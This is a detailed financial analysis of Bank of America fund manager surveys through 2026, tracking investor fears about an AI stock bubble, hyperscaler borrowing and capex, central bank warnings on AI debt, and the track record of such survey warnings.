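A dash marks a figure missing from news reports. The reports also leave out the net share of investors who said companies were overinvesting for all five months.

### April: the war crowds out AI

*BofA Fund Manager April survey* (Chanana, 2026) lists 193 panellists with $563 billion in assets. Since 170 of them answered the global questions, the 5% who named an AI bubble were eight or nine people. According to Jackson, fears about private credit and bond yields had also declined while Iran dominated the headlines.

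Managers cut their net overweight in equities from 37% to 13%, which interactive investor's *Gloom deepens for fund managers* attributes largely to the war. But they raised their overweight in technology shares from 7% to 14%, and the share of managers naming hyperscaler capital spending as the most likely source of a credit event fell from 24% to 17%. Some managers may therefore have become less worried about AI, rather than just distracted by the war.

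### May: a record move into shares

A month later, the net share of managers overweight equities had risen 37 points to 50%. Jackson (2026), in *Fund managers make record bet on equities as Iran fears fade*, calls this the largest monthly rotation into shares in the survey's history. A rise of that size would result if 63 of the 170 respondents moved from neutral to overweight, or if about half as many moved from underweight to overweight.

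Investors had become much less afraid of the war. More than half expected the Strait of Hormuz to reopen by the end of June, and the share naming geopolitical conflict as the biggest tail risk fell from 44% to 20% (Jackson's article gives the two figures in reverse order). Only 4% predicted a hard landing, and half still expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates within a year.

Much of the buying was in technology, where the net overweight rose from 14% to 33%, the highest since February 2024. In May, 73% of respondents named semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade, up from 24% in April. A crowded trade is one that respondents think too many investors have already made.

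Only 11% of the investors surveyed named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk. But the share who thought a systemic credit event would most likely start with capital spending by hyperscalers doubled from 17% to 34%. The increase was 3.7 standard errors, which is too large to put down to chance.

### Why the two answers can differ

Respondents can choose war or inflation on the tail-risk question, but on the credit-event question they choose among kinds of debt, such as private credit, consumer credit and emerging-market debt. A manager who fears inflation most can therefore still name the hyperscalers on the credit-event question.

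In the survey, 34% of the panel (about 58 people) thought a credit event would start with hyperscaler capex, while 11% (about 19) considered an AI bubble the biggest tail risk. At least 39 people must therefore have named hyperscaler capex on the first question and something other than an AI bubble on the second. The gap was even wider for private credit, where 42% thought a credit event would start but which only 6% considered the biggest tail risk.

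The two AI answers also refer to different losses. Shares in AI companies could halve without any hyperscaler missing an interest payment, and a manager who finds Nvidia's share price reasonable can still think Oracle has borrowed too much.

The share of managers who name hyperscaler capex as the most likely source of a credit event can double without any of them thinking AI debt has become more dangerous. Suppose a manager in April sees a 3% chance of a crisis starting in private credit, a 2% chance of one starting with the hyperscalers and a 1% chance of one starting elsewhere. In May the manager lowers the private credit figure to 1% and leaves the others unchanged. The manager's answer changes from private credit to hyperscaler capex, even though the estimated total chance of a crisis has fallen from 6% to 4%.

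Private credit did lose 15 points in May. If those had spread over the other answers in proportion, hyperscaler capex would have risen to

17% × 58 / 43 ≈ 23%,

which leaves 11 points unexplained. But people who left private credit may well have gone straight to the hyperscalers, since the two overlap. At the Milken Global Conference that month, Jim Zelter, the president of the investment firm Apollo, said that AI "can't be funded out of one structure or one marketplace". Companies would draw on their own cash, investment-grade bonds, infrastructure investors and private credit, as Fu and Lee (2026), in *AI is reshaping capital markets, say Milken confab attendees*, report. If everyone who left private credit had switched to hyperscaler capex, that alone would have brought it to 32%.

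It is harder to argue that private credit had become safe. Megan Neuburger of the rating agency Fitch told the same conference that credit quality had deteriorated more in the private part of the portfolio over the previous 12 to 18 months. The May figures do not show whether managers had become more worried about AI debt or less worried about private credit. The July figures are more informative.

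### June: the fear of a bubble returns

In June, 28% of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, placing it second, behind inflation and ahead of a disorderly rise in bond yields (investingLive, 2026). Dew (2026), in *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers*, and 卜 both give the 28% figure, and reports on the July survey confirm it as the previous month's reading.

The "400%" in Dew's headline is also correct, because the share rose more than fivefold, from 5% in April to 28%. But the war had pushed April's share unusually low. In February, before the war, it was already 25%. Dew's count of 198 managers with $540 billion covers the whole panel; those who answered the global questions managed $465 billion.

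Fear of an AI bubble rebounded largely because concern about the war faded. The share of respondents choosing geopolitical conflict fell to 12% in June. Among respondents who did not choose it, the share naming an AI bubble was 29% in February, 9% in April, 14% in May and 32% in June. By that measure, fear of a bubble was back to about its prewar level.

Fear of an AI bubble did not return as soon as the war faded. In May the share of managers citing geopolitical conflict fell 24 points, while the share citing an AI bubble rose only 6 points and the share citing inflation rose 14. Concern about a bubble rose more in June, after managers had bought a great deal of technology stock. The rally may have revived that concern, just as falling prices may have eased it in March.

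Fund managers cut their net overweight in equities from 50% to 38% in June, and in technology from 33% to 26%, according to *Why fund managers are still bullish* (Baxter, 2026). In the bank's Asian survey, 41% of respondents stayed overweight in AI without hedging. Another 41% were reducing their risk, for instance by betting against crowded AI shares or moving into defensive industries.

### "Boom" and "euphoria"

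The June survey also asked what stage AI stocks had reached. News reports paraphrase the question and give three of the answers:

- **Boom**, chosen by 56%: the rally gathers momentum, and fear of missing out draws in more investors.
- **Euphoria**, 21%: valuations reach extremes.
- **Profit-taking**, 9%: large investors begin to sell.

The other 14% is unaccounted for. The labels match a popular description of bubbles, based on the work of the economist Hyman Minsky, that has five stages: displacement (a new technology excites investors), boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. The remaining options were therefore probably displacement and panic. Dew writes that 9% thought it was the right stage to start taking profits, which presents a description of the market as advice.

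If the bank took its labels from that scheme, "boom" is an early stage of a bubble rather than its opposite, and a respondent who chose it may have expected prices to rise much further before they collapsed. Another respondent may have meant only that business was good.

In the July survey, according to Webull, 52% of respondents described the stage as boom and 23% as euphoria, while 43% said AI stocks were in a bubble and 48% said they were not. So at least 20% of respondents saw a bubble but did not choose euphoria.

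The survey also uses "boom" to describe a world economy with growth and inflation both above trend, which 41% expected in July. A headline about fund managers and a boom could use the word in either sense.

### July and August: AI debt takes first place

In July hyperscaler capex became the most common answer to the credit-event question, at 48%, against 34% for private credit. Newsquawk's *BofA's July Global Fund Manager Survey says sentiment has turned bullish* also gives the 48% figure. Hyperscaler capex had gained 14 points since May while private credit had lost 8, so at least 6 points of the gain must have come from other answers. This makes it more likely that worry about AI debt had really grown.

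An AI bubble was the most-cited tail risk that month, named by 45% of respondents, four times the share in May. But belief in a bubble had hardly changed. Between May and July, the share who said AI stocks were in one rose from 40% to 43%, and the share who said they were not fell from 50% to 48%. So most of the rise in tail-risk votes probably came from respondents who already suspected a bubble and were no longer more worried about a war or inflation.

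They had few other worries. A record 54% expected "no landing", meaning continued growth without a marked slowdown, and 2% expected a hard landing. Respondents answered after an interim deal to end the war and, as Masoni points out, mostly before fighting resumed.

In August, 56% of respondents expected no landing, and 49% expected stagflation, which the survey defines as below-trend growth with above-trend inflation. These shares add up to 105%, so some respondents must have expected both and were less optimistic than the term "no landing" suggests.

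Managers cut their net overweight in technology to 18% in July, little more than half the May figure, so Webull's article overstates the case when it says that nobody was selling the trade they feared most. Baxter (2026), in *Revealed*, describes the cut as a hedge against AI risks. Managers were still overweight in technology, however, and in August they bought it again.

The AI bubble remained the top tail risk in August, but its share fell to 32% as more fund managers named bond yields. Hyperscaler capex also stayed first on the question about the likely source of a credit event, with 38% against 23% for private credit, according to 许 in *美银全球基金经理调查：债市失控已升至第二大尾部风险，仅次于AI泡沫*. Both of those answers had fallen by about 10 points, so the other answers had together gained 21. Government debt may account for some of that gain, given the new worry about bond yields, but news reports don't break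 down the other answers.

Answers to a separate question suggest that concern about corporate debt was still growing. The net share of respondents who said companies had too much debt rose from 7% in July to 19% in August, the highest since March 2023. But the question covered all companies, so the answers don't show how many respondents were thinking of the hyperscalers.

### The case for the rally

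Investors bought shares that summer mainly because they expected profits to grow. In May, profit expectations improved by the sixth-largest monthly amount on record. Jones (2026) reports in *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August* that by August a net 37% of fund managers expected earnings to grow by more than 10% over the next year, the most since August 2021. High share prices are easier to justify if earnings catch up. A share priced at 24 times earnings would trade at 20 times if earnings grew by 20% and its price stayed the same.

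These are forecasts, and some of the expected profit depends on the spending in dispute. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chip maker books the whole sale at once, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over five or six years. Total reported profits therefore rise while construction continues, before anyone knows whether the data centres will earn back their cost.

Larry Fink, the chief executive of BlackRock, told the Milken conference in May, "There is not an AI bubble. There is the opposite." He cited shortages of power, computing capacity and chips in the United States. If customers are waiting for computing capacity, new data centres should be fully used as soon as they open, unlike the fibre-optic cables laid in the late 1990s.

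Fink has a financial interest here, since BlackRock earns fees on money invested in these companies, but the shortage he describes is good evidence that data centres are not standing empty. It is less reassuring to lenders, whose loans depend on customers paying enough for many years. A shortage shows that demand exceeds supply at today's prices, and some of the buyers are AI companies spending their own investors' money.

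The shortage of power can also hurt the companies that are building, and it was one of Subramanian's reasons for expecting an "air pocket".

### Nobody expects a cut

In July, 61% of fund managers expected no hyperscaler to announce a capex cut in 2026, and 28% expected at least one to do so. By August, the figures were 71% and 21%. Jones gives both August figures, and 许 and TMTPost's *美银调查：全球股票配置比例升至2021年以来高位* also report the 71%. That share is about 128 of the 180 people who answered the global questions.

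The question was whether any of the companies would announce a cut, though TMTPost words the result as a forecast that AI capex will not shrink. Meta could have trimmed its plans while the total kept growing, so the 71% were quite bold to predict that none of the companies would announce a cut.

Part of the increase from July may be due to the timing of earnings reports. Most hyperscalers report results in late July and late October, and usually update their spending plans then. In early July, respondents had two of these rounds ahead of them in 2026. By mid-August, one was left.

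Investors can expect no cut in AI spending and still worry about the debt, because lenders may be uneasy when they see no end to the borrowing. The danger for a chip maker's shareholders, by contrast, is that spending will be cut.

By August the consensus was no landing, no rise in interest rates, no cut in AI capex and no Democratic sweep in the midterm elections, according to Baxter (2026) in *Why fund managers are unshakeably bullish*. Hartnett had described the same four beliefs in July and thought a capex cut could do the most damage, according to Wallstreetcn. A cut would leave the hyperscalers with more free cash flow, so their shares might rise. If the Magnificent Seven still failed to reach new highs, Hartnett expected investors to bet heavily against banks, brokers and industrial companies, because growth would have lost one of its main supports. By November 52% of fund managers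 expected capex cuts, Kommersant reports.

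## September to early December 2026: the AI bubble returns to the top of the list

A disorderly rise in bond yields was fund managers' top tail risk in September and October 2026. An AI bubble returned to first place in November, chosen by 34% of respondents. Another 31% chose a credit event at an AI hyperscaler, so about two thirds named one of these two AI risks. By then the hyperscalers had been selling bonds at a record pace for more than a year, and lenders had started to charge them more.

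### Borrowing became dearer for hyperscalers but hardly for others

Since the spring, some of the hyperscalers' money had come from Europe. An American company may sell bonds in euros because interest rates are lower there, because it has bills to pay in euros, or because it wants buyers who don't already own a lot of its dollar debt. Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* puts the hyperscalers' bond sales in European currencies at $48 billion for 2026 up to the autumn, more than triple the 2025 total, which must therefore have been below $16 billion. Amazon's euro sale in March, worth about $17 billion, was by itself larger than the 2025 total.

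In *Big tech, big debt*, on the European Central Bank (ECB) blog, Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) counted about €40 billion of hyperscaler bonds in euros in August. These made up just over 1% of the benchmark indices for euro corporate bonds, but hyperscalers accounted for almost 10% of the new euro bonds that non-financial companies were selling. Because the indices reflect debt built up over many years, the hyperscalers' weight in them will keep rising if sales continue at this rate.

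AI companies already make up a far larger share of long-dated corporate bonds in euros than of the market as a whole. Their share of these long-dated bonds was nearly 8%, according to CEO Magazyn Polska's *EBC* (2026), a Polish report on an ECB study. A fund that tracks the whole market has little invested in them, but a pension fund that buys mainly long bonds, because it owes pensions decades from now, may have almost €8 of every €100 in a handful of AI companies.

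The study, *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Its summary on the ECB's website points to a mismatch between long-term debt and AI equipment that loses value quickly. If chips last six years, a company that sells a 30-year bond to pay for them will have to replace them four times before it repays the bond. Lenders must therefore trust the company to earn money from equipment that doesn't exist yet.

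Duquerroy and her co-authors found that investors had begun to demand higher spreads on the hyperscalers' euro bonds in response to news of higher capex and further bond sales, while other companies' spreads stayed stable. Oracle's weaker finances can't explain the rise, because the average spread for hyperscalers covers only Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which all have very high credit ratings.

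The prospect of more supply is enough to cause such a rise. An investor who expects Amazon to sell more bonds in three months at a wider spread has good reason to wait, or to demand the wider spread now. Demand also weakened a little. A new bond's cover ratio is the value of investors' orders divided by the amount on sale, and for Amazon's dollar bonds in March it was about 3.2 ($119 billion divided by $37 billion). From the middle of the year, cover ratios for hyperscalers' euro bonds edged down, while those for companies in the euro area held steady. According to the ECB analysis, this was probably a return to normal after unusually strong demand.

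The rest of the market was little affected. Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets* described growing pressure on European bond markets in early November, but in a letter of 6 November to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, reported only "small and temporary effects" on similar companies' bond sales. Some European companies had reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as a hyperscaler. The hyperscalers' own borrowing costs had risen in dollars and euros.

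Forecasts for the whole market were also mild. In September, analysts at the French bank BNP Paribas abandoned their three-year-old view that companies were issuing too few bonds to meet demand, and wrote that credit was becoming oversupplied. Yet they expected investment-grade spreads to widen by only six basis points in euros and seven in dollars by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. A widening of seven basis points would lower the price of a bond with a duration of eight by about 0.6%. BNP lends to AI companies, so it has some interest in a calm market, but its forecast fits what the ECB had measured by August.

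These findings mostly support the Bank of America strategists who argued in February that the bond market as a whole could absorb the new debt. They also support the clients who worried about AI borrowers in particular.

### Central banks count $3 trillion to $4 trillion of commitments

Spreads react to the debt that investors can see, but hyperscalers and their suppliers also have obligations off their balance sheets. Two central banks tried to measure these in November. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB found more than $4 trillion as of the second quarter of 2026, well above the companies' recorded liabilities. The ECB's total included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, found more than $3 trillion at seven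 large technology companies.

Both totals are several times larger than the $662 billion of future data-centre leases that Moody's had found at the five hyperscalers. The Federal Reserve counted other promises too, including guarantees, like the one Meta gave in Louisiana, and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it uses less.

Adding up such promises can overstate how much the industry owes to outsiders. Suppose Anthropic agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from Amazon, and Amazon agrees to pay a landlord $6 billion for the building that will house the computers. The two commitments add up to $16 billion, but Amazon can use Anthropic's payments to cover the rent, so only $6 billion leaves the two companies. Amazon also takes on risk, because it still owes the landlord if Anthropic cannot pay.

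Puga (2026), in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, and five other ECB authors compared the boom with the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They listed several resemblances, which Lichtenberg sets beside events from that time:

- **Hidden debt.** In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles back onto its own books. Hyperscalers' contracts to use other companies' data centres likewise keep debt off their books.
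- **Circular revenue.** Chip makers often finance their customers' purchases, as suppliers did in the dot-com years.
- **Doubtful ratings.** The bond market may not believe the credit ratings.
- **Long loans on short-lived assets.** Some loans will outlast the equipment they paid for.
- **Leverage outside banks.** Much of the lending comes from funds and other institutions that regulators watch less closely.

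If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt behind these contracts to appear gradually on the hyperscalers' balance sheets, which would worsen their leverage and ratings. In 2007, by contrast, Citigroup had to act within months when lenders refused to renew the short-term debt that financed its vehicles. Data-centre rents fall due over many years, so a hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or cloud services has time to adjust, though a small data-centre company with one big customer may not.

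Circular deals also affect reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon book gains when the value of their stakes in Anthropic rises, and Nvidia owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and the data-centre company CoreWeave. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić warned that circular deals make it hard to judge the real demand for AI. That weakens Larry Fink's argument that shortages of computing capacity rule out a bubble.

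Vujčić did not think euro-area banks had a material direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices, but they could suffer through their links with investment funds and other lenders. The *Review* also credits optimism about AI with supporting growth and markets during the energy shock. If that optimism faded, the loss of support could lead to an "abrupt market repricing", according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

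Lagarde's letter sounds calmer than the *Review*, published less than two weeks later, but the two hardly contradict each other. The letter mainly concerns whether AI borrowing had already raised borrowing costs for governments and other companies, while the *Review* considers what could happen if AI companies earn too little.

### September and October: bond yields lead the list

In early autumn, fund managers worried more about government debt than about an AI bubble. In September a third of them named a disorderly rise in bond yields as the biggest tail risk, according to Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026). Kommersant puts that share at 31–33% for September and October. The share naming an AI bubble was 23% in October, down from 32% in August.

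Higher energy prices had pushed up inflation, central banks were raising interest rates, and investors doubted that governments would control their deficits. Long-term government bond yields reached their highest levels in two decades, Xinhua reports. This was a sharp change from August, when, according to 许, 72% of fund managers expected the Federal Reserve to leave rates unchanged until after the midterm elections.

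AI may also have contributed to the worry about yields. Hyperscalers and governments both want to borrow for decades, from many of the same insurers and pension funds. If an insurer buys a 30-year Amazon bond instead of a US Treasury bond, the government has one fewer buyer and may need to offer a higher yield. Duquerroy and colleagues write that AI companies' demand for long-term funding had reportedly contributed to the rise in inflation-adjusted long-term US yields. Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* that experts still disagree about the size of the effect. In Europe, where the hyperscalers borrow less, Lagarde saw no significant effect on government yields.

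A respondent who feared that AI borrowing would drive up yields could therefore have chosen either answer. The fall in the AI bubble's share between August and October doesn't prove that managers had become more confident about the companies' finances.

Investors did become more willing to own technology shares. In October a net 37% were overweight the sector, above May's 33%, which had been the highest reading in more than two years. Only 30% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If the bank polled in the first half of October, as it had the year before, investors gave many of these answers just as chip shares were starting to fall.

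### What respondents knew in November

Semiconductor shares fell 27% from early October to mid-November, according to a Bloomberg story in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The companies that buy the chips had not reduced their spending plans. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. That was about $90 billion more than they had planned in February.

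By late October, Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow had turned negative, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). In 2025 both companies had still produced more cash than they spent on capex, so the ratios that had reassured bond investors in the spring were out of date.

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stricter rules would make data centres harder to build, which would hurt chip makers first and could leave a hyperscaler paying for equipment it has nowhere to install.

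Two days later, on 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists three worries behind the fall: how companies would finance AI, whether it would earn enough, and whether the Democratic victory would slow data centre construction.

Bank of America began its survey the next morning and closed it on 12 November. Respondents had just seen the election results and the market's worst day in a year, but not the two central banks' counts of hidden commitments, which came out on 17 and 18 November. Some of the worry in the November results may therefore have been a reaction to falling prices, just as some of October's confidence may have been a reaction to rising ones.

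In August, 37% of fund managers predicted that a Democratic sweep would push bond yields up and shares down. Shares did fall after the election, but the proportion of managers who named a disorderly rise in yields as the biggest tail risk dropped to 13% in November. This suggests the sweep did not frighten them in the way many had expected.

### The November results

The panel had 193 members managing $526 billion, and 169 of them, managing $461 billion, answered the global questions, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026).

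| Reading | February 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bubble as biggest tail risk | 25% | 32% | 23% | 34% |
| Hyperscaler credit event as biggest tail risk | – | – | – | 31% |
| Disorderly rise in bond yields as biggest tail risk | 17% | 27% | 31–33% | 13% |
| Hyperscalers as likeliest source of a credit event | 30% ("capex") | 38% ("capex") | – | 38% ("bonds") |
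| Private credit as likeliest source | 43% | 23% | – | 30% |
| Companies are overinvesting (net) | 35% or 33% | – | – | 38% |
| Expect a hyperscaler to announce a capex cut | – | 21% (during 2026) | 30% | 52% (within six months) |
| Net overweight technology | 5% | – | 37% | 12% |
| Net overweight equities | 48% | 56% | 44% | 41% |
| Cash, share of assets | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

A dash marks a figure that news reports leave out.

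About 57 people named an AI bubble, and about 52 named a credit event at a hyperscaler. The bubble's lead of five people is too small to mean much, but its 11-point rise from October is more convincing. If the October panel was about as large, that rise is 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change that large about 2% of the time.

Kommersant describes the second answer as concern about whether cloud companies can carry their growing debt, which is narrower than the fear of a bubble.

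The largest change was in what managers owned. Their net overweight in technology fell 25 percentage points, from 37% to 12%, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006. That could result from 42 of the 169 respondents going from overweight to neutral, or from 21 going from overweight to underweight. Many respondents must have sold, because falling prices alone would not have caused this. When technology shares lose value, they become a smaller part of both the manager's portfolio and the benchmark, so an overweight manager who does nothing normally remains overweight.

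In November 52% of respondents also thought that at least one hyperscaler would announce a capex cut within six months, up from 30% in October, a jump of about four standard errors. August's 21% isn't directly comparable, because that question covered only the rest of 2026. A six-month window from November also includes the results that hyperscalers publish around the end of January, when they usually set out their spending for the year.

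Many respondents would have welcomed a cut. Only 16% chose more capital spending as the best use of companies' cash, the lowest share since May 2020, early in the pandemic, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*. Another 42% preferred stronger balance sheets, and 33% preferred returning cash to shareholders. Hartnett summed up the message as "pause AI capex" and declared the euphoria about AI over.

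The investment banker Ilya Sushkov told Kommersant that investors had begun to care less about the technology's potential and more about whether the spending produces profit and free cash flow. The survey answers fit this, but they don't show that managers had lost faith in AI itself, since a manager can expect AI to transform the economy and still think that Meta is building too fast.

### Were investors more worried than in February?

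In November, a net 38% of respondents said companies were overinvesting, which broke February's record of 35% (or 33%). This is the simplest comparison between the two months, because respondents could not choose war or bond yields instead. By this measure, fund managers were at least about as worried in November as in February, but the rise of three to five points is too small to show that they were more worried.

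EconoTimes leaves out the word "net" and describes the question as being only about AI, repeating two errors from February's coverage. By coincidence, the share of respondents who named hyperscaler bonds as the most likely source of a credit event was also 38%.

The tail-risk answers are harder to compare. May's list did not include a hyperscaler credit event, and February's probably didn't either. A February respondent who feared that Oracle would fail to repay its bonds would most likely have chosen an AI bubble or private credit. In November the same person could choose a hyperscaler credit event.

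If everyone who chose the hyperscaler answer would otherwise have chosen an AI bubble, the bubble's share in November would have been

34% + 31% = 65%.

If none of them would have chosen the bubble, its share would have stayed at 34%, still above February's 25%. To pass the 45% recorded in November 2025 and July 2026, the bubble would have needed more than 11 of the other answer's 31 points, or a little over a third. That is quite plausible, because a hyperscaler failing to pay its debts is one way an AI bubble could end.

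However, some respondents may have chosen the hyperscaler answer only because the bank suggested it. Others may have switched from the bond-yield answer, which lost about 18 points in a month. An investor who feared that the world was issuing too many bonds could have chosen yields in October and the hyperscalers in November for much the same reason.

Answers to the question about the most likely source of a credit event are harder to compare between months because the reported wording changed. Reports gave the answer as AI hyperscaler "capex" in February and August, and as AI hyperscaler "bonds" in November, although "bonds" may be a reporter's paraphrase. "Bonds" is narrower, because capex can cause trouble through any kind of borrowing, including private loans and leases. A respondent worried about the private loans behind a leased data centre could have chosen "capex" in August but might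 have chosen private credit in November.

That could explain part of private credit's increase from 23% to 30% since August. It would also mean that the hyperscalers' unchanged 38% understates how much the worry had grown, because the narrower answer drew as large a share as the broader one. But the narrower answer could also have attracted respondents. Bonds can default, but capital spending can't, so some may have found "bonds" the more natural answer to a question about credit.

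Between February and November, the share of fund managers who chose hyperscalers rose 8 points and the share who chose private credit fell 13. The combined share fell only from 73% to 68%, so most managers had expected trouble from one of these two sources all year. With panels of this size, the 8-point gain is about 1.5 standard errors, which would be weak evidence of a shift even if the wording had not changed.

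### Worried about AI, but not about a recession

Only 3% of the same respondents, about five people, predicted a recession. Their cash holdings fell from 3.9% to 3.6% of assets, the lowest since August. They had sold technology shares, but a net 41% were still overweight equities.

A net 12% of respondents were still overweight technology, compared with 5% in February, and respondents still considered owning semiconductor shares the most crowded trade. Hartnett and colleagues thought investors were not yet frightened enough for shares to be a good buy.

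Since 52% of respondents expected a hyperscaler to cut capex and 3% predicted a recession, at least 49% expected a cut but did not predict a recession. The two views are compatible if the cut is small. Meta could trim its budget by a tenth while the others kept building, with little effect on the economy. A recession would be more likely if one company cut because lenders had become reluctant, since the others would face the same lenders.

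Other forecasters shared the managers' optimism. Al Bayan reported that Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% over the next twelve months, to 8,700, and that Morgan Stanley thought the boom in AI spending could make 2027 a good year for taking risks. Goldman's forecast implies that the index stood at about 7,440 in mid-November. Despite the fall in AI shares, that was above the 7,100 Subramanian had forecast for the end of 2026.

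Asked which asset would do best in 2027, 36% of the fund managers chose global shares, 24% chose US shares and 17% chose gold. The preference for shares outside the United States fits their other answers, because the companies building the most data centres are American.

### Early December: Hartnett warns about AI credit

Share prices had not recovered by early December. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), slightly below its level after the crash of 5 November. 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that chip shares had lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

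Hartnett thought that shareholders were too optimistic about 2027. In *美銀示警AI信用風險* (2026), a report carried by Taiwan's Yam News on 5 December, he warned that share prices did not reflect the risk of a hard landing and named a credit crunch in the AI industry as a possible trigger. This was much gloomier than the "air pocket" that the bank's equity strategists had predicted a year earlier.

His argument starts with the value of AI companies' collateral. Suppose a data-centre company borrows $70 million against chips worth $100 million. If chip prices fall by 40%, the chips are worth $60 million, less than the loan. The lender may then refuse to renew the loan or demand more collateral, and the company may have to sell chips, which pushes prices down further. Hartnett mentions falling prices for memory chips, processors and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge their customers.

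The danger is greater for small data-centre companies and special-purpose vehicles than for Alphabet or Microsoft. The largest companies usually borrow based on the credit of the whole business, without pledging particular chips as collateral. Cheaper chips also reduce the cost of anything a company has yet to build.

Cheaper tokens can raise or lower revenue, depending on how fast usage grows. If the price halves and customers use three times as many tokens, revenue rises by 50%. If they use only one and a half times as many, revenue falls by 25%, leaving less money to pay lenders. The same uncertainty about usage growth divides those who see a bubble from those who don't.

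Hartnett also worried about the supply of new debt. He expected markets to face $2 trillion of US government bonds, $2 trillion of investment-grade corporate bonds and as much as $500 billion of AI-related shares and debt. Some of the AI debt is probably also counted in the corporate total. So much borrowing could push yields up even while the economy slowed, and persistent inflation could force the Federal Reserve to keep raising interest rates in 2027. In that case, the top fears from October and November would both come true.

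Investors were already moving money out of bonds, withdrawing $12 billion in the week to 2 December, the third weekly outflow in a row. That week they put $96.3 billion into money-market funds and $22 billion into shares. In February, Bank of America's credit strategists had argued that steady inflows would offset the risk from AI. Outflows like these would weaken that argument, though three weeks of them don't refute it, and the $12 billion figure covers all kinds of bonds.

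Before becoming optimistic about shares, Hartnett wanted to see a clear end to the Federal Reserve's rate rises, a fading threat of an AI credit crisis, and better prospects for a soft landing, in which inflation falls without a recession.

The bank had not published its December fund manager survey by 5 December. In 2025 it polled managers from 5 to 11 December, so the next results were probably less than two weeks away. Respondents would still have to judge how likely a capex cut was before seeing the hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027, most of which were due around the end of January.

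## How well these surveys have anticipated market trouble

Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, about a year after an AI bubble first topped fund managers' list of tail risks. The timing alone does not show that the managers saw the fall coming. They name a biggest risk every month, and US shares fall by a tenth every 20 months or so, so some warnings will precede a fall by chance.

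Readers use the survey answers in different ways. Some use them to forecast, and consider a risk more likely to happen if many investors name it. Others want only a record of what investors feared and owned at the time. Contrarians trade against the majority because they believe prices tend to rise after most investors become frightened and fall after most become confident.

### Past warnings and what followed

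Since 2011, the top tail risks named by fund managers have included a eurozone debt crisis, a "hard landing" in China, trade wars, the coronavirus and inflation, according to a chart in BofA's *Bull Crash* (2025). The pandemic and inflation happened, but the euro did not break up. Tail risks are unlikely, so most top answers will probably not come true even if fund managers judge risks well.

A fairer test is how soon shares fell after a striking survey result. The table uses BofA's dates for falls of about 10% or more in the S&P 500.

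| Survey | Result | Next large fall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 61% saw above-normal risk from the business cycle | began 9 October 2007, −57% |
| March 2017 | 34% called global shares overvalued, the most in 17 years | began 26 January 2018, −10% |
| June 2020 | 78% called shares overvalued, the most since 1998 | began 3 January 2022, −25% |
| January 2021 (credit investors) | 48% cited an asset bubble | the same fall |
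| May 2021 | 35% named inflation as the top tail risk | the same fall |
| March 2025 | 55% named a recession caused by a trade war | already under way since 19 February |

The 2007 figure comes from Investment Executive, which describes a sudden credit squeeze that fits September of that year. The other figures come from Shen's *More Investors Than Ever Think the Stock Market Is About to Fall* (2017), Oberoi's *BofA Survey* (2020), Axios, ThinkAdvisor (2021) and the bank's March 2025 report.

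The time between a warning and the trouble that followed ranged from a few weeks to 18 months. Three of the warnings preceded the same fall in 2022, so they can't count as three successes. This list also includes only results that journalists chose to report, and a complete one would include many worries that have since been forgotten.

The credit investors' warning in January 2021 most resembles the one in February 2026. The share citing an asset bubble had jumped from 18% in November to 48%, and the share citing inflation from 17% to 42%. The coronavirus and rising interest rates ranked above both. If each of those drew at least 48%, the four shares total at least 186%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one concern. The 48% is therefore not comparable with the 23% who named an AI bubble as their single top concern in 2026.

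The investors of 2021 were right about inflation, and bond prices fell heavily in 2022 as central banks raised interest rates. But the S&P 500 first gained about 27% during 2021. After the 25% fall that followed, it stood at

1.27 × 0.746 ≈ 0.95

of its level at the start of 2021. Someone who sold that January and bought back at the exact low in October 2022 would have avoided a loss of about 5%, before dividends. Anyone who bought back much earlier or later would have done worse than an investor who had ignored the warning.

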